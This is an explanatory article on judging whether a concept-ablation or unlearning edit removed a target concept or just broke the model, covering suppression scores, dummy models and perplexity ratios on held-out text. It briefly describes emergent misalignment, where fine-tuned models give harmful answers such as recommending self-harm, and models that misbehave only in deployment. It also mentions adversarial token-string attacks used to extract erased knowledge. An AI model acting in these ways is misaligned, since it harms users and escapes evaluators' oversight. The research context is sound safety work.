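# Telling concept ablation from model collapse: perplexity gates and their alternatives

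## What concept ablation does, and why a broken model can look like a success

Concept ablation is an edit to a language model intended to remove one concept or behaviour and leave the rest of the model intact. The target might be knowledge of bioweapons, somebody's phone number, or a habit such as agreeing too readily. Some researchers do this for safety or privacy. Others remove an internal signal to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Both groups use a suppression score, which is any measure of how much less the edited model expresses the concept. But a model too damaged to write a sentence doesn't express the concept either, so it can get a perfect score. Researchers therefore usually also check that the edited model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before, typically by measuring perplexity.

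### Tokens, log-loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word could plausibly be blue, green or clear, but not refrigerator. The last step inside the model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, as Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* explains. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

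The same probabilities give a way to grade the model. Take a real text, look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take natural logarithms, average them and flip the sign:

log-loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-loss)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the actual tokens, each given the tokens before it. Log-loss is in nats per token.

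Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so their mean, the log-loss, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. Now suppose an edit drops the third probability to 0.001 and leaves the other two unchanged. This one token raises the log-loss to 3.00 and the perplexity to 20, for a perplexity ratio of 5 between the edited model and the original.

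### Activations and directions

The model passes the incoming tokens through a stack of layers to produce logits. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token position. This list is called the activation. It is a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per number. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

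The idea that a concept is a direction in this space owes a lot to a 2013 finding about word vectors, described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". So adding a fixed vector to "king" gives a result near "queen", and one can think of that fixed vector as gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) generalizes this by writing an activation as a sum of vectors, one per concept. If that description were complete, ablating a concept would just mean removing its vector from the sum.

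This doesn't hold for every concept. The survey lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle that takes two dimensions. In the two models they examined, researchers found no linear representation of relations that rarely appear in training text, such as who runs which company. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a concept's direction has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. They also distinguish two questions that people often confuse: whether a concept can be read from an activation, and whether later layers use it. If later layers don't use a direction, removing it shouldn't change much, however well it predicts the concept.

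### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit projects the direction out. A common way to find the direction, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes, is to average the activations over prompts that show the concept, subtract the average over prompts that don't, and scale the difference to length one. Call the result u. The edit replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u) u

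where the dot product h · u measures how far h reaches along u. In two dimensions, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then h · u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the part to subtract is (1.2, 1.6), and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with u is zero, so anything later in the model that reads along u now reads nothing. Researchers can also multiply the subtracted part by a number, the strength of the edit. Strength 1 removes the component and strength 2 reverses it.

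If a second concept, which the edit isn't meant to remove, lies along (1, 0), its reading falls from 2 to 0.8 because the two directions aren't at right angles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that other concepts would be unaffected if their directions were at right angles to the removed one, but that this is rarely exactly true in real models. The amount of damage varies a lot. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested removing a direction that carries part of the general tendency to answer yes or no in 19 models. Perplexity tended to rise most in the models where that direction lay closest to the main axis of ordinary-text activations (a rank correlation of 0.73).

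Editing a single layer is often not enough, because later layers can add the removed component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projects the same direction out at all 80 layers of its model. The unwanted behaviour still appeared in 9 completions in one half of the test and 5 in the other.

A second kind of edit works on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a few active components from a large dictionary. The SAEs studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) have about 65,000 components. Each component is a feature, which people label by the texts that activate it. To switch a feature off, the researcher encodes the activation, sets that feature to zero, decodes the result, and runs the rest of the model on it. The decoded activation differs from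 the original even with every feature left on, so Hoang and colleagues use a decoded activation that still has the feature as their baseline. Otherwise, the autoencoder's own error would count as an effect of the ablation.

Another method keeps the original activation and subtracts only the feature's contribution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, add α · z · d to the activation, where z is how active the feature is and d is its direction. Setting α to −1 would remove the contribution, but they used −2, which reverses it.

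A feature's label is also a less reliable guide to the effect of removing it than it looks. When Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different contexts, the logits rarely moved in a consistent direction. Effects were more consistent for features tied to facts, such as a city's country, than for features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of removing operation features were mostly inconsistent.

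The third kind changes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A weight edit stays in the model, whereas an activation edit lasts only while software keeps intervening in the computation. Much of this work is called unlearning. Its bluntest method is gradient ascent, which reverses training on the text to be forgotten, so that each step lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. The objective has no natural stopping point, since a log-probability can fall without limit, and it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Later methods add a term to preserve the model's behaviour on other text, but the forgetting term still tends to dominate, according to earlier work cited in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

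Other weight edits do give the model a target. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the activations on the topic being removed towards a random vector. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model so that on bioweapons text it behaves more like the same model given a prompt describing a novice, and less like the same model given a prompt describing an expert. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) edits the weights more finely, first splitting those of the feed-forward layers into small features.

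### Ablation during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) shows why developers might want to ablate concepts. In July 2025, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* introduced CAFT to counter emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. The ordinary fix is to add training data that demonstrates good behaviour. That works only if someone has noticed the bad behaviour, and evaluation would not reveal it in a model that misbehaves only in deployment.

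CAFT changes how a model is fine-tuned without changing the training data. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, using either SAE features or the main axes along which activations shift during fine-tuning. Some of the directions found this way respond to text about crime, violence or secrets. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the insecure code with those directions projected out, which blocks both activations and the training signal along them. The finished model runs without this intervention. With the main-axis version, misalignment fell 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code.

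A model that had learned next to nothing from the fine-tuning would also show little misalignment. So the developers compared CAFT with training on fewer insecure examples, and at the same level of code vulnerability the CAFT models were much less misaligned. This rules out a failure to learn as the explanation, but not every other one. A commenter objected that zero isn't a neutral value in the residual stream, so setting a component to zero may push the model towards the unwanted concept or away from it. The developers then tested removing the activations and blocking the training signal separately. In one model, removing only the activations worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other, it had no effect, and blocking only the training signal recovered most of the benefit. They say they don't know why the two models differ.

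The timing of ablation can also matter. In a later single-author test, *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), switching off four SAE features while the model generated text left the rate of unwanted behaviour at 88%. Switching features off during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a loss on a coding test that the author describes as modest.

### Four explanations for one result

Li and colleagues give a clear example of the problem using TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. One question is what the parents of an author, Takashi Nakamura, did for a living. The original model answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, a small Llama model only repeated the word "always". The probability of the old answer, the word overlap with it and a third forgetting measure were all 0.00,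 the best possible value on each.

A result like this has at least four explanations. Researchers hope for targeted removal, in which the model loses the concept but otherwise still works. A model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence of targeted removal. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", collects cases in which a paraphrase, another language or a little further training brought back the supposedly forgotten content.

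General collapse explains the "always" model. Collapse here means a broad loss of language ability that the edit causes. "Model collapse" also names a separate problem, the decay of models trained on their own or other models' output. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats that decay like an epidemic, and *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses it as a way to unlearn. Some unlearning studies do check for collapse in the first sense. For example, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) runs a gibberish classifier over the answers and measures performance on material the model should have kept.

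Damage can also stay local. When Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, its score on MMLU, a broad exam, barely moved (58.5 to 57.5). But the perplexity of the text it wrote on the erased topics, as scored by a separate language model, rose from 6.0 to 24.8. On Llama3-8B, the same method lowered the MMLU score from 62.1 to 40.1 while the perplexity of the text improved, so neither measure could have replaced the other.

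Blanket refusal is a different case, because the model's language can be intact even though it has learned to decline. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model can refuse to give an answer while it still ranks that answer above the alternatives. One way to check is to rank the answer options by the model's preference. After unlearning with the paper's proposed method, the correct option's average rank moved from 1.47 to 2.63, where random ordering would give 2.5. That looks much more like lost knowledge than refusal alone would.

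The remaining explanation is that any push of that size, in any direction, would have lowered the score. An exact phone number seems especially vulnerable to this because every digit has to be right, whereas ordinary prose usually has several acceptable next words. In their privacy experiments, Lee and colleagues tried to suppress names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses in three models, across 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. Judged by the drop in log-probability alone, 17 of the 36 looked like successes. Only one still did when they also required the private tokens to fall in the model's ranking and the effect to be at least five times that of a random push of the same size.

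A single method can produce several of these outcomes on different prompts. *TULIP* (2026) compared the answers of different unlearning methods and found that RMU revealed the supposedly forgotten information on some prompts and produced degenerate text on others. Another method, LUNAR, often refused to answer, as its designers intended.

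## Suppression scores that a broken model satisfies

Researchers can test a suppression score by running it on dummy models whose condition they already know. The simplest dummy is the original model with no edit. Another writes gibberish, for example by repeating one word. A third answers every prompt with a refusal such as "I can't help with that." If the gibberish or refusing model scores as well as the edited model, the score alone isn't evidence that the edit removed only the concept.

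### What four common scores measure

The most direct score is the fall in the log-probability of the answer the model should no longer give. Suppose the answer has ten tokens and the original model gives each one a probability of 0.9, so their log-probabilities add up to −1.05. A broken model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary lowers this total by 103 nats.

A refusing model gives most of its probability to openings like "Sorry", so the probability of the old answer's first token might drop to 0.0001. But each later token is scored with the answer's earlier tokens given, and a refusing model may give those later tokens probabilities as high as before. The answer's total log-probability then falls by 9.1. After a targeted edit, the model might still give high probability to the same kind of sentence but only 0.01 to each of the two tokens that carry the fact,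 in which case the total falls by 9.0.

So the refusing model and the targeted edit look the same, and the gibberish model looks eleven times better than either. Reporting the fall token by token would help, since in this example the refusal affects only the first token and the targeted edit affects only the tokens that state the fact.

Many researchers instead let the model write and check the text for the concept with a list of keywords or a classifier. Gibberish almost always passes. A refusal usually passes too, but a keyword check may fail it if it names the concept ("I can't discuss bioweapons"). Comparing the score with the original model's is important because few models mention a concept in every reply. If the original mentions it in 30% of replies, an edit that does nothing already scores 70%. According to *Position*, when a field ranks unlearning methods by the absence of answers,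 methods built to block answers have a structural advantage, and progress comes to mean more reliable blocking.

Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options. Software often scores these exams by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so a refusing model can keep its original accuracy, while the gibberish model and the targeted edit both score near 25%. If the researcher grades the model's written answer instead, refusals and gibberish both count as wrong, and accuracy drops towards zero. A score far below chance is a warning sign, but a researcher who assumes that lower is better would mistake it for an excellent result.

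The last common score is text overlap with the forbidden answer, often measured with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can score high by matching parts of the answer that have nothing to do with the fact. For example, if the answer is "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a mechanic while his mother was a florist," a model that has forgotten both jobs but remembers the style might write "plumber" and "nurse" instead and still match 11 of the 13 words. The gibberish model would match none, so it would get a far better suppression score.

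The table below gives each model's expected scores. All follow from the definitions except the 64%, which is the accuracy of an unedited Zephyr-7B model on questions about hazardous biology.

| Score | Untouched model | Gibberish model | Always-refusing model | Targeted edit | Can it tell the last three apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in target log-probability | None | Very large | Large | Large | No, and gibberish looks best |
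| Concept absent, by keyword or classifier | Original rate | Near 100% | Near 100%, unless the refusal names the concept | Near 100% | No |
| Multiple choice, comparing option probabilities | 64% | About 25% | Up to 64% | About 25% | Only the refusing model stands out |
| Multiple choice, grading written answers | 64% | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 25% | Only the targeted edit stands out |
| Text overlap with the forbidden answer | High, up to 1.00 | Near 0 | Low | Low to high, depending on shared phrasing | No, and gibberish looks best |

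### Tests of the scores themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 suppression scores on models they had trained for the purpose. Thirty models had learned the facts about fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, in various formats, and thirty had trained on similar data without those facts. For each score, they calculated how often it would rank a model with the knowledge above a model without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE reached 0.79 and the plain probability of the answer reached 0.82. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. It came out best overall and reached 0.92.

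However, the sixty models included none that an edit had broken. A second test, of how well the scores hold up after a model is compressed or trained further, excluded every model that had lost more than 20% of its general performance. Dorna and colleagues argue that nobody would use such a model. That's reasonable for their purpose, but it means the 0.92 isn't evidence about collapse. A model that only writes "always" can't complete any answer, so extraction strength would also count it as perfect forgetting.

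The ranking of scores also depends on the set-up. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar comparison on a model that handles images as well as text, again comparing versions trained with the knowledge to versions trained without it. Two word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L, ranked first and second.

### The loss-term experiment on Zephyr-7B

In 2024, Gandikota and colleagues produced a clear case of a broken model with excellent suppression scores. They trained Zephyr-7B with their own method, removing one of its three training terms at a time, and measured what changed. The erasing term makes the model treat bioweapons text as a novice would, the retention term keeps its predictions on other text close to the original model's, and the fluency term trains it to write coherent replies to prompts about the erased topic.

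Hazardous knowledge here means accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. MMLU uses the same format. In MT-Bench, another language model grades open-ended replies out of ten. Reverse perplexity is a separate model's perplexity on what the edited model writes about the erased topic.

| Version | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
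|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| All three terms | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| No erasing term | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retention term | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency term | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |

The version with no retention term suppresses hazardous knowledge better than any other in the table, with scores of 24.3 and 25.8, about what guessing would produce. But its MMLU score of 23.6 is also about chance level, and its MT-Bench grade fell from 7.3 to 1.2, so it lost nearly everything else along with the hazardous knowledge. The full method is a far better result despite its slightly worse suppression score.

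The version with no fluency term is broken more narrowly. Its MMLU and MT-Bench scores look normal, but it writes gibberish when prompted about bioweapons, the erased topic. Neither test would have revealed this, because neither includes questions on that topic.

A model can collapse even with every loss term in place. When Gandikota and colleagues applied the older RMU method to Mistral-7B, they searched over settings and chose a run that lowered hazardous knowledge without completely destroying MMLU performance. The chosen model still fell from 59.7 to 27.1 on MMLU, with a biology score of 33.5. Li and colleagues later compared seven unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, which all ended with biology accuracy between 26% and 29%. Their MMLU scores ranged from 43% to 55%, and the method with the worst biology score had the best MMLU score. With biology scores this close, the suppression score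 was almost no use for judging which method was better.

Something similar happened in SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public competition to remove sensitive content from two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1 billion. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), one team's report, gives a task score of 0.964 on the larger model, but that model's MMLU score fell from 0.509 to 0.275. On the smaller model, the team's MMLU score fell from about 0.27 to 0.24, which the team considered acceptable. But the smaller model was already close to guessing before the edit, so its score had almost no room to fall. The three leading teams scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU with this model. The organisers concluded in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that most systems struggled to stay useful while fully removing the content.

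### Innocence, specificity and seamlessness

Gandikota and colleagues evaluate erasure by three criteria. Innocence means that the model no longer has the target knowledge, which they test with multiple-choice questions and with probes, simple classifiers used to predict the right answer from the model's activations. Specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, which they test with MMLU and MT-Bench. Seamlessness means that the model still writes fluently when asked about the erased concept. They test this with reverse perplexity, using Llama-3.1-8B to score the edited model's replies of up to 500 tokens to WMDP questions, because the edited model's perplexity on its own writing could be biased.

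The criteria cover different failures. A model that outputs gibberish meets the first but fails the other two. A model that refuses only on the erased topic can meet the last two while still retaining the knowledge, which the multiple-choice questions and probes may detect.

The weak point is the use of reverse perplexity to measure seamlessness. In a test on Llama3-8B, setting the weight of the retention term to zero took biology accuracy to 25% and MMLU to 24%, but reverse perplexity was 9.2. At the other weights, where MMLU stayed above 60%, reverse perplexity ranged from 7.9 to 10.7, so the collapsed model looked as fluent as the others. Raising the weight from zero to 0.5 brought MMLU back to 61%.

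Perplexity can miss degenerate text partly because loops are easy to predict. Once a scoring model has seen a few repetitions, it assigns the next one a high probability. Another variant of the Zephyr-7B experiment replaced the targets of both the erasing and fluency terms with random ones. Its reverse perplexity was 9.5, slightly better than the full method's, yet the sample reply that Gandikota and colleagues print from it repeats the nonsense word "crefactor" with a rising number.

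The current version of the paper adds robustness as a fourth criterion. Its main test searches for a string of odd tokens that, when added to the prompt, makes the model give a forbidden reply. The search succeeded within 200 steps on the original models and still failed after 5,000 on the edited ones. A model that outputs gibberish would also pass this test. For example, the RMU model's printed reply under the same attack is a jumble of words and symbols. Training the edited model on the erased text is a more informative attack. It raised biology accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2%, well short of the original 64.4%.

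Dorna and colleagues measure fluency by running a classifier trained to recognise gibberish on replies to prompts about the forgotten material. They combine this measure with performance on material the model should have kept, using a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any of its parts is low. Li and colleagues also use a harmonic mean for their overall TOFU score. Their unedited 8-billion-parameter model gets 0.01 for forgetting and 0.73 for usefulness, which gives an overall score of 0.02, where an ordinary average would have given 0.37. A model that produced gibberish would also score low overall, because its usefulness would be almost zero despite high forgetting.

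The standard for a good forgetting score has also changed. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the material. Such a model still scores above zero on some measures, because it can guess and write plausible sentences. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, the untouched model scored 0.00 for forgetting, and a model retrained without the material scored 0.31. GradDiff, a method that combines gradient ascent with a retention term, scored 0.97. Dorna and colleagues treat this higher score as a case of forgetting too much, because a model that assigns unusually low probability to the deleted text reveals that the text was once in its training data.

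The ideal model's value also depends on the set-up, so anyone using it as a reference has to measure it in their own. In Li and colleagues' runs on the same benchmark, where the task was to forget 10% of the authors, retrained models scored 0.57 to 0.58.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that traces of deleted data can remain in a model's internal representations after its outputs look clean, so every unlearned model should be compared with a retrained one on both. The SemEval organisers say, in effect, that this is too expensive for a large language model, which would have to be retrained from scratch. TOFU avoids that expense by testing whether models can forget fictional authors, whom they learn about only in a short final round of training. For a concept such as deception or bioweapons, which is spread throughout ordinary training text, there's usually no retrained model to compare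 with.

### Spurious unlearning

The opposite error is also possible, where a model scores low but works well and still gives the answer. In October 2025, Li and colleagues called this spurious unlearning. They studied negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent that puts less weight on examples the model has already forgotten. One question was which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original model answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

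The scores suggested a lot of forgetting. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, and the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, from 0.63 to 0.34. ROUGE-L is low because the new answer shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with a much longer sentence. So a correct answer scores 0.20, while the invented "plumber and nurse" answer above would match 85% of its sentence.

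Li and colleagues explain this with what they call the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one sentence, others become more likely. The largest gains tend to go to sentences that were already likely, and many of these are rewordings of the original. To test this, they sampled answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. An automated judge rated the most likely group closest in meaning to the forbidden answers. The NPO model's answers were nearly as close, and much closer than those of a retrained model.

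The comparison with the retrained model is important because some of the individual examples are weak. English, for instance, is an easy guess for an author's language. In another example, the question is how a childhood in Taipei inspired Wei-Jun Chen's work on sustainability, and the model replies that growing up in Taipei influenced his writing on sustainability, all of which it could have got from the question. A better example is the request for a book by Xin Lee Williams with a theme similar to "The Town That Drowned". The NPO model named "The Village That Vanished", which is correct and hard to guess. The probability score for this example was 0.17 and the ROUGE-L score was 0.36.

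*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reports a related problem with the choice of test text. Researchers made a model unlearn a fantasy novel, then calculated seven unlearning scores on three sets of text: the novel, material derived from its meaning but worded very differently, and material the model should have kept. The scores registered forgetting on the novel but did not measure it reliably on the derived material. This gap appeared in all four repetitions, which used different random seeds. A low score on the exact text used for the edit is therefore weak evidence that the concept has been removed, even when the model is otherwise intact.

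*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), whose team came second of 26 teams, also concludes that ROUGE-based scores and tests of whether a text was in the training data aren't enough to show that unlearning succeeded.

### Automated judges

A common response is to have another language model grade the answers. Li and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to score each answer from 0 to 5 for naturalness and again for similarity. The naturalness grade is meant to catch replies like "always always always", and the similarity grade to catch rewordings of the forbidden answer. But a fluent refusal would do well on both, so these grades can't distinguish lost knowledge from a refusal to share it.

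One automated judge can also count degenerate text as a success because the concept is absent, while another counts the same text as a failure because the reply is useless. Small differences in their instructions could cause this. The similarity prompt that Li and colleagues published defines a 5 as both success and a meaning identical to the answer the model should have forgotten. A judge reading the word "always" repeated many times could justify a 5 by the first definition and a 0 by the second. Running the judge on a few gibberish replies and a few copies of the forbidden answer would show which definition it follows.

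### Scoring dummy models first

Researchers should score the dummy models before looking at the edited one. This takes little work. If a score uses only written text, they don't need an actual dummy model and can submit the same refusal, or a page of one repeated word, as the reply to every prompt. For scores based on probabilities, they can make a gibberish model by strengthening their own edit until the output breaks down, and a refusing model by instructing the original to decline everything. If they can afford a retrained model, they should include it in the comparison, because it gives the score that a perfect edit should get.

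The tests meant to catch collapse should also be run on a dummy. If a 1-billion-parameter model starts near chance on MMLU, its score can't drop much even if the model collapses, and a looping model can pass a reverse-perplexity check. If a dummy does as well as the edited model on a suppression score, that score should count only alongside another test that the same dummy fails. MMLU was such a test for the Zephyr-7B model with no retention term, but catching the problem in the one with no fluency term required reading what it wrote about the erased topic.

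## Measuring the perplexity ratio on held-out text

A model that only repeats "always" gets excellent suppression scores, but it would be very bad at predicting a Wikipedia article. The perplexity ratio measures this kind of damage by dividing the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text by the original model's perplexity on the same text.

### From log-loss to ratio

The researcher chooses a text, cuts it into passages and splits them into tokens. They run the original model over each passage and record the probability it gives to each actual next token. Then they repeat the run with the edit switched on. The test scores both models on the same tokens, and neither model generates any text.

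These probabilities give each model's log-loss, and the ratio follows:

perplexity ratio = e^(edited log-loss) / e^(original log-loss) = e^(edited log-loss − original log-loss)

The ratio therefore depends only on the increase in loss. A rise from 2.00 to 2.14 nats per token gives a ratio of 1.15, and so does a rise from 3.00 to 3.14. The natural logarithm of the ratio gives the increase in nats per token.

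| Perplexity ratio | Increase in log-loss (nats per token) | Probability of the correct token, as a share of the original (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 1.15 | 0.140 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.693 | 50% |

The perplexity ratio depends only on the average change in log-probability per token. A ratio of 1.15 could mean that every token lost 0.14 nats, or that 2% of tokens lost 7 nats each and the rest lost nothing.

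The formula above averages the log-losses before exponentiating, and this order affects the result. If an edit leaves perplexity unchanged on one passage and quadruples it on another of the same length, averaging the log-losses first gives a ratio of 2, whereas averaging the two passages' ratios gives 2.5.

Both runs also need the same set-up, because perplexity depends on it as well as on the model. For example, many models expect a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, left it out by default and measured a perplexity of 5.47 for LLaMA2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, included it and got 5.13. The BOS token may not account for the whole difference, but dividing the first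 figure by the second gives a ratio of 1.07 for an unedited model.

It's also easy to accidentally run the test with the edit switched off. Some software applies an activation edit only to tokens the model has just generated. A fixed text has no such tokens, so the edit does nothing and the ratio is exactly 1. The edit should act on the same layers and positions as it did when the researcher measured suppression.

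The held-out sample can be small, so small differences in the ratio may be noise. *Written Once, Read Differently* used 100 passages of up to 256 tokens each, or at most 25,600 tokens in total, in its main test of how much ablation harms the model. One Mistral model had a ratio of 0.997 after the edit, which is better treated as no change than as an improvement. Because the original and edited models predict the same passages, researchers can calculate the increase in log-loss for each passage and see how much it varies.

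### What the text must be held out from

Held-out text is text that played no part in designing the edit. The original model may have seen it in training, but the edited model started from the same weights, so the comparison is still fair.

The held-out text should be separate from any text the researcher used to find the direction or train the edit. This matters most for weight edits with a retention term. If the text for that term came from Wikipedia, a low ratio on Wikipedia mainly confirms that the training worked, and the ratio on news or code could be higher.

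Activation edits can have a milder version of this problem. *Written Once, Read Differently* sets the component along the direction to an average value calculated on 100 WikiText-2 passages, rather than to zero, and also uses WikiText-2 for the perplexity test. One average per layer can't store much about particular passages, so the overlap probably makes little difference to the ratio. But because both steps use WikiText-2, the edit's effect on perplexity for very different text is unknown.

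Text used to choose the layer and strength is no longer held out either. If a researcher tries nine settings and reports the lowest perplexity, that figure will tend to be too low, because it is partly due to chance on those passages. *Written Once, Read Differently* ran its whole experiment three times with different test questions, calling each run a seed. For each seed, it took the settings that worked on the other two seeds, picked the one that raised perplexity least there, and then measured the increase on the seed left out.

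For Qwen3-1.7B, the table of averages over seeds includes a setting that met the suppression target and lowered perplexity by 1.0%. Choosing the setting and measuring perplexity on different seeds instead gave an increase of 61%. Some settings were available in only one seed, which may account for part of this gap. Even so, anyone who picked the best entry in the table would have reported that the edit did not raise perplexity.

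Finally, the held-out text should contain as little of the target concept as possible, because a successful ablation should make the model worse at predicting text about that concept.

### Human text and generated text

Some researchers instead calculate perplexity on text the models generate. This measures something different from perplexity on held-out text, and researchers must also choose which model scores the text.

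*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) describes a watermark, a hidden signal that makes a model's writing identifiable later. The method adds SAE directions for grammatical structures, such as the passive voice, to the model's activations while it writes. Like concept ablation, this edits activations and could damage the writing. To check for damage, Harel-Canada and Sahai generated text from 100 prompts with and without the watermark, then divided the perplexity of the watermarked continuations by that of the plain ones.

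The average excludes the prompts because both versions share them, so including them would dilute any difference. Suppose a 100-token prompt precedes a 200-token continuation whose log-loss rises by 0.3 nats per token. The ratio on the continuation alone is 1.35. Including the prompt lowers the average rise to 0.2 nats and the ratio to 1.22.

They scored the text with the same Gemma-2 model that had written it. They argue that a separate scorer such as GPT-2 would mix the distortion caused by the watermark with the general difference between GPT-2 and Gemma-2. With self-scoring, a ratio of 1 means the watermark hasn't changed how well the model predicts its own text.

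Gandikota and colleagues made the opposite choice to avoid the bias of self-scoring. Both concerns are reasonable, and for concept ablation the unedited model is a good compromise because it shares the edited model's general tendencies but has none of the damage. The edited model should not score its own text, because a broken model can assign high probability to its own nonsense. For the same reason, self-scoring in the SLAM experiment makes sense only if steering is off during scoring.

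A ratio on generated text is harder to interpret than one on fixed text. SLAM's ratios were 1.24 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.36 for the 9-billion-parameter one. Since SLAM deliberately changes the grammar, some of that increase could come from less common sentence structures rather than worse writing. Three other watermarks scored between 0.30 and 0.42 because their text was repetitive, so a ratio below 1 isn't necessarily good either. The models also write different texts, which change with each random sample.

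Fixed human text avoids these problems and is the better choice for a perplexity gate. The model under test assigns the probabilities, so nobody has to choose a separate scorer. But the model never has to continue from its own mistakes in this test, so somebody still has to read what it generates.

### A large increase from a single token

A high ratio can also come from damage at one position in the text. *Written Once, Read Differently* studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. The model sees a question such as "Is chess a sport?" with Yes or No already filled in, then answers another, such as "Is chess a game?" The coupling is the difference that the filled-in answer makes to the second answer.

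The experiment found a direction in the activations that carries this influence, then ablated that direction at every position across a band of layers. This left at most 14% of the coupling in any of the 19 instruction-tuned models. Perplexity rose by 9% or less in 14 of them but by much more in the other five. The experiment then repeated the ablation at every position except the first token of the text.

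| Model | Ratio, every position edited | Ratio, first token spared | Coupling left, every position edited | Coupling left, first token spared | MMLU change, every position edited (points) | MMLU change, first token spared (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.40 | 1.101 | 0% | 0% | −23.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.86 | 1.003 | 7% | 13% | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.81 | 1.002 | 7% | 14% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
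| Qwen3-4B | 1.44 | 1.013 | 3% | 5% | −1.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.15 | 1.003 | 6% | 7% | −0.8 | +1.3 |

When the first token was left unedited, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and the coupling was still almost gone. In the exception, Gemma-2-27B, the increase in log-perplexity fell from 2.73 nats per token to 0.10, so about 96% of the original increase had come from editing the first token.

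For Gemma-2-27B, the original ratio of 15.40 reflected real damage, since the model lost 23 points on MMLU. Qwen3-32B's perplexity rose by 81%, but its MMLU score barely changed, and 93% of its answers to single yes/no questions stayed the same. With only 200 MMLU questions per seed, the test could have missed a small loss, but these results are far from general collapse. A researcher who looked only at the ratio would probably have rejected the edit.

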